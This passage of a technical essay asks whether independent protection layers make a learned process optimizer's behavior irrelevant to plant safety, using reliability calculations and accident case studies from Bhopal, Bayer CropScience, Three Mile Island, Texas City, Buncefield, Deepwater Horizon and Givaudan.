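Two of the accidents also support the barrier view, however. T2's explosion probably began with an ordinary cooling system failure, and a disk set at 75 psi would probably have prevented it. At Kuraray, an outlet pipe that pointed upward might have been enough. Leveson's method also gives no frequencies, so an owner who has to show that ruptures will occur less than once in 100,000 years still needs layer of protection analysis.

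The main disagreement is about whether engineers can list the hazardous events in advance. If they can, a barrier for each event provides much of the protection needed. Leveson doubts that they can in complex systems, because many hazards arise from interactions between parts that each work properly. Washington's lead problem, for example, arose from the combination of a safe disinfectant, old pipes and several years of earlier chlorine treatment.

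### Repeating the study for the optimizer's range

If the original study did not consider the conditions in which the optimizer may run the plant, the owner can commission a new one that does. The team would need the full range of every set point the optimizer may change and the fastest move it may make. It could then check each trip's worst case against that range, recalculate the relief sizes, and check where each relief line discharges. Such a study would easily catch the slow temperature trip. It would also have had a good chance of preventing the T2 explosion if the team had insisted on tests above the intended operating temperature.

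Such a study could restore much of the argument that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. If a fixed limit outside the optimizer kept it within the studied range, the study would cover any policy it learned, even after repeated retraining.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Suppose an optimizer sets 20 variables, each of which can be low, normal or high. Taking one deviation at a time, as a HAZOP usually does, gives 40 cases. Taking two at a time adds another 760. All possible combinations come to about 3.5 billion, not counting differences in the order or speed of the changes. Koelemij's worry about individually reasonable changes applies to the cases that the HAZOP team never reaches. A simulator can search many more cases, but it will find only the reactions that its programmers included. A simulator of T2's process built from what the owners knew would have left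 out the second reaction.

The order of events mattered at Kuraray. In 2015, a hazard study team there considered low temperatures in the same reactor and recorded them as an operating problem with no safety consequence. The team identified the right deviation but missed what would happen if someone then warmed the reactor under pressure.

The same team did recognize that ethylene from the relief systems could kill workers in a fire or explosion. They recommended a study of the danger to personnel, which management declined without recording why. They also recommended that the control system open a valve to the flare automatically at high pressure, but the company postponed this work until 2019, the year after the fire. The CSB reports that Kuraray now reviews its safeguards every five years using layer of protection analysis. That interval may be adequate for a plant that changes slowly,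 but an optimizer that keeps learning could, within weeks, move the plant into conditions that no one has studied.

A hazard study cannot list a reaction that nobody knows about. Kirmeyer, Giani and Reiber, who worked for Washington's water utility and its consultants, say the utility's response led to a "new understanding of corrosion chemistry". They had an interest in presenting the problem as unforeseeable, and regulators were already concerned about corrosion. In February 2000, EPA required the city's treated water to have a pH between 7.7 and 8.5. Still, a hazard team that met before the switch would probably have checked the pH and approved the change.

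EPA responded in 2007 by requiring utilities to get approval for any significant change in water treatment, as Renner reports. This checks the decision before any harm can develop, and it suits a single switch from one chemical to another. But an optimizer that adjusts doses every few minutes might never make a change large enough to need approval, even if its adjustments over a year altered the water as much as a switch would.

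## How people weaken protection layers

A protection layer stays as reliable as the hazard study assumed only while people keep it in the condition that study was based on. Over the years, technicians forget to restore a bypassed trip, managers raise a trip point because it stops production too often, and tests and repairs fall behind schedule. Operators learn to ignore an alarm that sounds for no reason. Of the 34 incidents HSE analysed, 12 had their primary cause in operation, maintenance or later changes.

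An optimizer with no access to the trip cannot do any of this. But it can change how dangerous each lapse is, and its good record gives people reasons to allow more lapses.

### What a lapse costs the example vessel

A bypass disables a safety function on purpose, usually so that a technician can test it while the plant runs, or so that operators can start up through a condition that the trip would reject. Suppose the vessel's trip spends 1 percent of the year in bypass, about 88 hours. Every demand in those hours goes straight to the relief valve, so the bypass adds 0.01 × D to the hazard rate. The table shows ruptures per year with that bypass, and separately with proof tests every two years instead of every year:

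| Demands per year (D) | As designed | Tests every two years | Trip bypassed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.00011 | 0.00017 |
| 10 | 0.00018 | 0.00019 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

At the original demand rate, late tests and the bypass each double the risk. At ten demands a year, late tests hardly matter because the hazard rate is already near its upper limit, but the bypass adds 0.1 hazardous events a year and makes ruptures more than six times as frequent. The limit exists because hidden failures are rare, so it doesn't apply to bypasses, which may start every week and can each let a demand through.

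The 88 hours may also fall when demands are more frequent. Start-ups produce more than their share of demands, and operators most want a bypass during them. If a fifth of all demands came during start-ups and operators bypassed the trip for every start-up, the bypass would add 0.2 × D, twenty times the figure above, for the same number of hours.

Late tests seldom affect only one device. A budget cut that postpones the trip's test probably postpones the relief valve's too. Both PFDs then double, and with one demand every ten years, ruptures become almost four times as frequent.

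Testing more often, which could in principle offset extra demands, has a limit of its own if the trip has to be in bypass during the test. Suppose each test takes two hours with the plant running. The chance that the trip is out of action is then about

λτ/2 + b/τ

where b is the length of a test in years (0.00023). Shorter intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The sum is smallest with a test about every eight weeks, when it is 0.003, compared with 0.01 for yearly tests. So testing can make up for roughly a threefold increase in demands. Beyond that, the owner has to stop the plant for each test or install a second channel that stays in service meanwhile.

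People can also weaken protection by raising the trip point. With the slow feed valve and a rise of 2 bar per second, the pressure peaks 12 bar above the trip point. Raising the trip point from 100 to 110 bar would prevent many costly shutdowns, but the pressure would then peak at 122 bar in a vessel that withstands 120. The trip would still pass every test at its new setting. An optimizer that earns more at high pressure strengthens the commercial case for raising the trip point, because it shows how much more money each extra bar would bring in.

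### Bhopal, 1984

Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, the safety valve on a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, opened and released methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates readily. The official death toll was 2,153, and IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, cites unofficial estimates above 16,000. Water had entered the tank and set off a runaway reaction. The American company Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the plant's operator, investigated. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarizes its findings, including the state of the layers that night:

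| Layer | State on the night | Out of service since | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to keep the MIC at about 0°C | Off, with the MIC at 15–20°C | June | Accounts differ |
| High-temperature alarm | Disconnected | The refrigeration shutdown | Nobody reset it for the warmer tank |
| Scrubber, to neutralize vented gas with caustic soda | On standby, manual start only | October 23 | MIC production had stopped |
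| Flare, to burn vented gas | Not operating | Date uncertain | Maintenance |

Accounts differ on why the refrigeration was out. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) says the plant had moved it to another area. *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, a page by campaigners for the victims, says a manager turned it off to cut costs. Both may be true. The Los Angeles Times article *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reports that Union Carbide's executives conceded the unit had been out for five months, in violation of company standards. If the example vessel's trip were out for five months of a year, a rupture that year would be more than forty times as likely as the owner assumed, even at the original demand rate.

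Two of the layers went out of service because of decisions about other things. Without refrigeration, the tank was always warmer than the alarm's setting, so the alarm was useless unless someone reset it. Once production stopped, staff saw less need for the scrubber, although 41 tonnes of MIC remained in the tank. Loss Prevention Bulletin attributes the scale of the disaster to this step-by-step loss of well-designed safeguards. That may be slightly overstated, since it is unclear whether the scrubber and flare could have handled so fast a release. But refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, and a working alarm would have given the operators more time. The pressure rose from 1.1 to 1.7 bar around a shift change, and the new operator thought the reading was normal because it was within the usual range.

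ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, records that the rupture disc and safety valve worked as expected and kept the tank intact. But they sent the gas to treatment equipment that was not running.

How the water got in is still in dispute. Union Carbide suggested that someone may have added it deliberately, but it may also have leaked in from pipes that workers were washing nearby. According to the irrelevance argument, the protection layers should make the cause unimportant, but at Bhopal they were out of service whichever way the water got in.

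*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces the water in the tank to a series of workarounds. To save money, the builders had used carbon steel instead of stainless steel for the vent pipes, which was acceptable as long as a constant flow of nitrogen kept out moist air. But the pumps that moved MIC to the next unit were unreliable, so staff began to push it out with nitrogen pressure instead. This required them to keep the vent valve closed, which stopped the nitrogen flow through the pipes. The pipes rusted, and the rust turned MIC vapor into a solid that clogged them. Staff cleared the blockages with water, which had to be kept out of the tank. An earlier article in the series, AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, similarly describes how one failed pump could defeat several safeguards.

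Their account of the final step is a reconstruction, but the habit is documented. The official Indian investigation, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), found that the operating staff accepted both the clogging and the washing as routine. A bypass log would have recorded none of this, because pushing liquid with nitrogen and rinsing a pipe do not disable a safety device.

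### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Union Carbide's other MIC plant, at Institute, West Virginia, always kept its stock at 5°C or below. Bayer CropScience owned the plant by 2008, when a vessel exploded during a start-up on August 28. Two workers died, and the authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how the staff had come to bypass the interlocks, which automatically keep a valve shut until conditions are safe.

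The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by breaking it down in hot solvent. The breakdown gives off heat, so the feed had to enter a large volume of solvent already at 135°C, where the methomyl decomposed as fast as it arrived. In a cooler vessel, it would accumulate and then react all at once. One interlock kept the feed valve shut below the minimum temperature, and another kept it shut unless the liquid was circulating.

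Operators told CSB that the weak heater could reach only about 130°C, so some of them regularly bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature. The reaction then supplied the missing heat. This had worked at earlier start-ups, and nobody had fixed the heater.

On the night of the explosion, the usual bypass was in place, but this time the unit was restarting with a new control system, whose programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Operators did not fill the vessel with hot solvent first, so it was almost empty when they began feeding it. Because of valve and instrument faults upstream, the feed contained up to 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the design concentration. The temperature and then the pressure rose out of control, and the vessel burst.

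The relief system opened but could not protect the vessel. Its designers had sized it for a vessel containing less than 2 percent methomyl, and CSB estimates that this one contained at least 40 percent. The original design documents concluded that no relief system could protect the vessel above the concentration limit. The relief device shared no parts with the interlocks, but it was adequate only if they worked. When the operators bypassed the interlocks, they also defeated the relief device. An analyst who multiplied the two PFDs would have counted the same protection twice.

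Bayer's hazard study team had missed the problem in 2005. The team covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours per section. It assumed that the interlocks stayed active in every operating mode, and so decided that the vessel needed no further protection.

An MIC storage tank stood 70 feet from the explosion, and its blast shield held. But the air monitors that should have warned of an MIC leak were not running. Their analyzer had malfunctioned in May and set off false alarms, and technicians had not repaired and restarted it, although the tank stayed in use. Staff in the emergency center assumed the monitors were working.

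A defender of the irrelevance argument can fairly object that Bayer had no real safety instrumented system. The interlocks ran in the control system, so the plant failed the argument's first premise regardless of upkeep. The hazard team had itself said that there was no real safety instrumented system, and had noted that operators could change programs and alarm settings without permission. A separate system with locked bypass switches would have been harder to defeat. But the weak heater would still have given the staff a reason to unlock the switches at every start-up, and whoever held the key would have faced the same pressure to restart. CSB's account of access is inconsistent. It says that bypassing required a password the operators did not have, but also that a lack of password control let the staff do it.

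### How one layer weakens another

The Bayer team added no protection because it trusted the interlocks. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes this kind of problem more generally. It asks whether more guards would make American nuclear sites more secure after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and gives three reasons why extra layers can backfire. An added layer can introduce a common cause of failure, such as a guard who is working for the attackers. People shirk when they assume that someone else will catch the problem. They may also overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel protected. The design researcher Don Norman endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

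Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, makes a similar point about the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. Defense in depth assumes that every defense can fail, so people have to keep each one as reliable as they can. According to Future Media Training's *Defence in Depth*, the page for one of his training films, a crew that treats a test as redundant because it trusts an earlier defense has abandoned the principle. In another film, *Falling dominos of Macondo*, he explains why the well's barriers were not operationally independent. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* reports that people took risks with every barrier, partly because they assumed the others would catch any problem.

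In a process plant, then, two layers that share no equipment can still fail together because of what people believe about them. People who accept the irrelevance argument have less reason to watch the optimizer, review its updates or ask why it now runs the vessel at a higher pressure. Meanwhile, the technicians see that the optimizer holds the pressure steady and that the trip has not acted for years, so a late test seems harmless. If the first attitude triples the demands and the second doubles the test interval, the example vessel ruptures five times as often, even though neither group would call its behavior reckless.

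Overcompensation can do more harm. In the earlier example of a fluctuating pressure, a manager who trusts the trip might agree to raise the set point from 89.5 to 92 bar. That small change would increase demands on the trip from one in ten years to about 29 a year.

The vessel is still safer with its trip than without it, as long as nobody bypasses the trip. With a careful controller and no trip, the relief valve would face 0.1 hazardous events a year. With the trip, the ceiling keeps that rate below 0.02, no matter how careless people become about the optimizer. But if there are ten demands a year and the trip is bypassed 1 percent of the time, the rate is about 0.12, slightly worse than with a careful controller and no trip.

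The limited evidence for Sagan's mechanisms fits this fairly well. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system. Common causes made the system backfire and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not show how guards or technicians behave. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, describes further harmful effects and cites interviews suggesting that they had occurred at some American nuclear plants. He still concludes that the arguments only call for careful thought about the number of guards and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. The same applies to trips, but Sagan and Hopkins do undermine the practice of calculating each layer's reliability as if nobody knew about the others.

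### Operators who seldom have to act

Operators stop many upsets before they cause a trip. Doing this well takes practice, and an optimizer that handles most upsets removes most of that practice. It may also mask a fault that an operator would have noticed, for example by opening a steam valve further and further as a heater fouls.

The Bayer accident shows how an operator without enough practice can misread a plant. Management had decided the methomyl operators did not need full training on the new control system, because they had used the same system on a neighboring unit. One operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about how much solvent to feed. On the last evening, the board operator saw the vessel's temperature climbing and believed the heater was working. The heat was actually coming from the runaway reaction. A steam valve was closed, but a faulty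 reading showed steam flowing. When the pressure alarm sounded, he suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, so he sent two colleagues to look, and both were near the vessel when it burst.

The case is only indirect evidence because these operators were new to their system and had not lost skills through years of automation. Many were working 60 to 70 hours a week, and the CSB could not determine whether fatigue contributed. One accident also cannot show how fast skills fade.

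Suppose the vessel has one upset a year and the operators catch nine in ten, in line with HSE's figure, so that the trip faces one demand every ten years. If the operators' skills fade and they miss three in ten, demands triple and ruptures almost triple. The optimizer would have to prevent two-thirds of upsets to make up for the lost skill. It might well do that for the ordinary disturbances it trained on, but the remaining upsets would then be the unusual ones, which operators are least likely to have practiced.

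### Bypass logs, time limits and audits

The usual reply is that plants know about all these lapses and control them. Staff must log each bypass and get it approved, the bypass expires after a set time, and auditors look for overdue tests. The American standard for safety instrumented systems requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches.

Bayer had several of these controls, but the plant did not fix the problems they found. A company audit in 2005 found weaknesses in how the site tracked corrective actions, and federal inspectors cited the same failing that year. Bayer introduced a new tracking system in 2006, but its own assessment in 2007 found that the deficiencies remained. When the vessel exploded, some actions from that assessment were more than nine months overdue.

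One failed plant is weak evidence against audits in general, because investigators write reports about plants that explode and rarely about plants where an auditor catches a forgotten bypass. For the same reason, accident reports cannot show how often trips are out of service. A plant can track this for its own trips with a bypass log, if people fill it in, and an owner who relies on the irrelevance argument should be able to say how many hours each trip spent in bypass last year.

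Even with a well-run log, time in bypass needs a limit, and the right limit depends on how often the trip is needed when the optimizer is running. Suppose the owner lets bypasses add no more than a tenth of the tolerable rupture frequency. At one demand in ten years, the trip may then spend about nine hours a year in bypass. At one demand a year, the allowance is 53 minutes, and at ten a year, five minutes. A limit set for the old controller could therefore be far too generous if demands are more frequent under the optimizer.

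The owner can avoid most of this by lowering the demand rate during the bypass. Before a technician disables the trip, an operator could switch off the optimizer and hold the pressure at 80 bar, well away from the trip point. Stuck valves and lost cooling water would still cause some demands, but the optimizer would cause none. With 88 hours of bypass a year, this would also give the shift crews some regular practice at running the vessel without the optimizer.

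## Accidents in which the last protection layer failed

At Bhopal and Bayer CropScience, staff had taken protection out of service before the accident began. In most of the accidents below, the last layer was in service, or people believed it was. Each excursion got past the ordinary controls and the last device meant to stop it, and caused harm. Operators or conventional equipment caused all of these excursions, with no learned optimizer involved. They bear on the irrelevance argument because that argument depends on the last layer stopping an excursion whatever its cause.

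### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was running at about full power when a pump that supplied cooling water stopped. Nothing was carrying the heat away, so the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose until a relief valve opened. The reactor then shut down automatically, as designed.

Two emergency water supplies backed up the relief valve. One should have fed the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor circuit, but a valve was closed on each of its two lines. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other, according to Physics Today. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them. The other supply automatically began pumping cold water into the reactor about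 two minutes into the accident.

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The Kemeny Commission's official *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* traces the delay in stopping the leak to a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also did not keep the emergency injection running. The Commission agreed that if they had, this would have been "a relatively insignificant incident", but it looked for the fundamental causes in what had confused them.

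Part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the nuclear industry's trade group, NEI, reports that in 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people because they had not shown that they received a radiation dose large enough to affect health.

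The accident contradicts the premise that the safety system works whenever the plant needs it. A relief valve has to open and then close again, but the PFD of 0.01 for the example vessel's relief valve covers only failures to open. If that valve stuck open, the vessel would not burst but would lose its gas.

The order in which the layers act affects how often this can happen. The example vessel's relief valve opens only after the trip has failed, about once in a thousand years at the original demand rate. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve opened first. If the example vessel worked that way, its relief valve would open on every demand. With ten demands a year, a valve that stuck open once in a hundred openings would stick about once in ten years, compared with once in about 5,500 years if the trip acted first.

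### BP Texas City, 2005

In March 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was restarting a unit that makes high-octane components for gasoline. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, operators pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower without draining any from the bottom, contrary to the start-up procedure. After more than three hours, the liquid overflowed into the piping at the top of the tower.

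Three relief valves protected the tower from high pressure, and all three opened. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such releases, whose stack was open to the air. The drum quickly filled, and liquid shot out of the stack. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* describes a CSB simulation in which the vapor covered much of the nearly five-acre unit before it was ignited, most likely by an idling diesel pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the deaths occurred in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

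All three relief valves worked, if judged only by whether they opened. But nothing downstream could handle the liquid they released, and, as at Kuraray, the relief discharge caused the harm. The accident therefore contradicts the premise that the safety system covers every serious hazard.

Texas City also shows how separate layers can depend on one piece of equipment. According to CSB, the drum served 58 relief valves. BP had not completed the study needed to determine whether the drum was large enough, and information on its original design basis and capacity was missing. For any release too large for the drum, the PFD of the valve and drum together is 1, however reliable the valve is. Someone analyzing one vessel at a time could still count each valve as an independent layer.

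### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of December 10, 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, began to fill with gasoline from a pipeline. *Buncefield*, a report by the joint regulators of Britain's major-hazard sites (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes two level controls. A gauge let employees monitor the filling, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to stop it automatically if the tank became too full.

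Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the gauge's reading stopped changing at about 3 a.m., although gasoline kept arriving at 550 cubic meters an hour. The switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipeline and sounded an alarm, but it was inoperable. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* reports that the switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and that nobody had fitted one because the supplier had not told the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator why the padlock mattered.

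Accounts differ on when the tank overflowed. Process Engineering reports that it should have been full by 5:20 a.m., while IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire report finds* reports that gasoline began to spill from the roof vents just before 6. The vapor cloud exploded, and the fires wrecked much of the depot. Nobody died, but the damage exceeded $1.6 billion, making it Britain's costliest industrial disaster, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

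The Buncefield overflow is the clearest counterexample to the premise that the safety system works whenever the plant needs it. It also shows a limit of the ceiling on the hazard rate. That ceiling exists because a demand can go unanswered only after a random hidden failure has disabled the trip, and such failures are rare. The Buncefield switch was instead disabled by its missing padlock, and it would have stayed that way until somebody noticed. During that time, the overflow rate was equal to the demand rate, and the gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August.

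The safety system's speed was not the problem. Between 3:00 and 5:20, about 1,280 cubic meters of gasoline flowed into a tank whose level did not appear to change. Anyone who compared the inflow with the reading could have noticed the discrepancy. The gauging system had a function that compared the expected movement of the level with the measured one and could raise an alarm. A paper published by JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that this function appears not to have been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

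Because the switch had failed, the outcome depended on how the control layer behaved. A learned optimizer in charge of filling might have done better than the people on shift. If it predicted the level from the flow, it could have detected the frozen gauge within minutes. But an optimizer that relied on the gauge would have kept filling, and nothing else would have stopped it.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

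On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working on BP's Macondo well, under about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. A cementing job meant to seal the well temporarily had failed, and the crew misinterpreted the pressure tests that could have revealed the failure, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*. Oil and gas began to flow up the well.

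The last layer was the blowout preventer, a large assembly of valves and hydraulic rams on the seabed. Some of its rams close around the drill pipe. The blind shear ram, the last resort, is meant to cut through the pipe and seal the well completely, but it did not seal the well. The blowout and the fires that followed killed 11 people and injured 17 (CSB, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, 2014), and the well leaked oil and gas into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

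Investigators agree that the drill pipe was off-center but have disagreed about how it got there. The Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) examined the preventer after salvage crews raised it, and concluded that the off-center pipe had stopped the shear ram from closing fully, according to *DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP released* (Dittrick, 2011). Early investigations assumed that the pipe had buckled days after the blowout began. ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon pipe buckling caused blowout preventer failure* reports that CSB concluded the pipe probably buckled within minutes, and that the ram probably did activate that night but punctured the pipe instead of sealing the well.

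The crew closed the rams around the pipe, a sensible emergency response that sealed the well for a while. According to CSB, this also created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, which made it buckle out of the shear ram's reach. If so, a reasonable action by the crew disabled the last layer without touching its controls, which contradicts the irrelevance argument's premise that nothing the control layer does can undermine the protection.

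CSB's account rests partly on a model of how the pipe buckled, and summaries of it often include the word "likely". But Oil & Gas Journal reports that CSB had a full set of test data for the preventer that other investigators lacked. Even if the pipe buckled for some other reason, the accident still shows a gap in coverage, because the shear ram could not work with the pipe off center.

The example vessel would have a milder version of the same problem if its shutdown valve could not close against a fully open feed valve, as supposed earlier.

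The preventer had other hidden faults. CSB found two wiring errors and two failed backup batteries in the shear ram's controls. It still concluded that the ram probably activated, so repairing these faults would not have been enough to seal the well.

### The 2017 attack on safety controllers

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to change how they worked. These computers decide when to shut the plant down. They went into their fail-safe state, and the plant shut down safely.

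The attack contradicts the premise that the safety system is independent, at least if independence means that nobody can change it from elsewhere. But the safety system also tripped, as it is designed to do when something is wrong with it, so a defender of the irrelevance argument can count the shutdown as a success. One safe shutdown does not show that the next attack would end the same way.

Intruders carried out the attack, and it does not suggest that ordinary optimization software would alter a trip. But a safety system's separation from other computers depends on how the plant connects them, and it can be lost without any change in how the plant runs. Installing a learned optimizer often adds connections for data and software updates, so the owner has good reason to check the separation again at that point.

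### Givaudan, 2024

A more recent accident comes from a plant that made caramel coloring in Louisville, Kentucky. On November 12, 2024, a 2,500-gallon reactor burst, killing two workers and seriously injuring three others. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the control layer's actions with the state of the reactor:

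| Time (p.m.) | Reactor | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2:39 | Vent valve closes without a command, and the pressure passes its set point of 0.8 bar | Keeps heating with steam, because the temperature is below its set point |
| 2:40 | Vent valve stays closed | Commands the valve to open fully |
| 2:47 | Temperature passes its set point of 149°C, with the pressure at about 2.3 bar | Shuts off the steam |
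| 2:48 | Temperature reaches 152°C | Turns on the cooling water |
| 2:54 | Relief system opens, and the pressure drops briefly before rising again | Keeps cooling |
| 2:57 | Reactor bursts after a last recorded pressure of 16.3 bar | |

CSB could not determine why the valve closed. The controller followed its program throughout, but the program treated temperature and pressure separately, so the controller kept heating the reactor for about eight minutes while the gas could not escape. CSB thinks this heat may have helped speed up the reaction. A controller that cut off the steam as soon as the vent stopped responding might have prevented the accident or at least given the crew more time, although CSB does not estimate how much.

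The last layer was a bursting disc followed by a relief valve, both set at 75 psi (5.2 bar), the reactor's maximum working pressure. Both opened, and CSB concludes that the relief system "functioned as designed", but it was about a quarter of the size needed. The heat had accelerated the decomposition of the sugar, which gave off carbon dioxide faster than the valve could release it.

The CSB also found through modeling that the reactor would have survived with the disc alone. The relief valve behind it restricted the flow because its opening was only a third as large. Engineers often put a valve after a disc because the valve can close again and keep the rest of the contents in.

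When the company installed this reactor in 2021, it based the undersized relief system on that of a similar reactor, for which it had no record of the design basis. In 2012, after tests on another recipe showed a rapid rise in temperature and pressure, the company had fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made that product, but it did not test its other recipes. CSB's tests after the accident showed that the sugar begins to decompose at about 131°C, below the batch's normal set point.

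Like T2 Laboratories, this case contradicts the premise that the safety system covers every serious hazard. In both cases, the production record showed no sign of the danger. The plant in this case had made the product since at least 2012, including at least four times in the same reactor during the month before the explosion.

The control room staff had the last chance to limit the harm. Procedures required everyone to evacuate once the reactor passed its safe operating limits, but no alarm signaled this, and training had not made the danger clear. Staff stayed to find the fault. The control room, 40 feet from the reactor, collapsed on the two who died.

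### Dow and Shell: when the protection is part of the problem

A relief system can also spread an accident to other equipment. CSB's *Explosions, Fires, and Toxic Ethylene Oxide Release at Dow Louisiana Operations* reports that workers at Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, left portable lights inside a drum after maintenance. On July 14, 2023, debris from the lights punctured a bursting disc, and ethylene oxide, which is flammable and toxic, entered the relief piping. Dow had filled that piping with nitrogen in 2020 to prevent ignition, but the nitrogen had leaked out and air had replaced it. The ethylene oxide ignited, and the flame traveled about 50 feet to the relief valve, lifted it, and passed into the drum, which exploded. The accident released more than 31,000 pounds of ethylene oxide.

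The relief piping was there to protect a cooler from the expansion of warming liquid. CSB says that Dow could have removed this hazard when it replaced the cooler in 2010, which would have made the relief line unnecessary. In a layer of protection analysis, the line would count as a protection layer for the cooler, but the calculation would not include the drum explosion.

A company can identify a hazard and still have no automatic protection against it. On June 4, 2025, an engineer at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, inadvertently opened two valves at once, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and exploded. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*, Shell's hazard analyses had identified this backflow as potentially fatal. But Shell had not configured the available engineered safeguards for that state of the furnace and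 relied on 11 administrative controls, which work only if people follow procedures. The accident killed nobody and caused about $95 million in damage.

### How far these accidents count against the argument

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every case. Buncefield shows that a safety system does not always work when a plant needs it, and Givaudan shows that relief devices do not cover every serious hazard. However, a careful defender has already given up both of these claims and says only that safety systems fail as rarely as their ratings imply. To test that weaker claim, it helps to ask whether the calculations behind the ratings would have included these failures at all:

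| Accident | What was wrong with the last layer | Would a routine test of the device have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Relief valve did not close again | Only if the test checked closing |
| Texas City | Drum too small for the discharge | No |
| Buncefield | Switch lacked the padlock that kept it working | Yes, if the tester knew what the padlock was for |
| Deepwater Horizon | Drill pipe out of the shear ram's reach | No |
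| Givaudan | Relief system too small for the reaction | No |

Only the Buncefield fault resembles the hidden failures in the PFD formula, and it came from a misunderstanding rather than wear. At least three of these accidents would still have happened if the owners had tested all five devices every month. Because these are famous accidents rather than a random sample, they can't tell us what share of all failures lies outside the formula. But the last layer can still fail in several known ways when its PFD is good.

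Accident reports cannot show how often such failures happen. CSB investigates accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, so it has no reason to investigate a trip that works normally. At Dow, a pump shut down automatically because of high vibration at about 6:52 p.m. CSB recorded this successful trip only because the plant exploded later that evening.

The company with a thousand vessels illustrates the effect. At one demand per vessel every ten years, it has 10,000 demands in a century. The table shows what happens to them if the two layers are independent and equally reliable:

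| PFD of each layer | Trip works | Trip fails, relief valve works | Ruptures | Share of ruptures in which both layers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 9,700 | 291 | 9 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 100% |

Reports on ruptures describe only cases in which both layers failed, whether the equipment is good or bad. Telling good equipment from bad also requires the number of vessels and the number of demands they had, which published collections rarely give. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases*, CSB's four volumes of incident reports cover 81 serious incidents in 31 states, but a failure rate can't be calculated from that count alone.

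Selection also exaggerates how often layers fail together. In the earlier calculation for the vessel, b was the fraction of each layer's PFD due to causes that disable both layers. If b is only 1 percent, shared causes already account for half of all ruptures. At 5 percent they account for 85 percent, and at 10 percent for 93 percent. Accident reports should therefore often describe layers that failed for related reasons, even if such causes are rare. The reports are not good evidence that most layers are closely linked, but it still makes sense to look for shared causes first, since they produce most of the ruptures.

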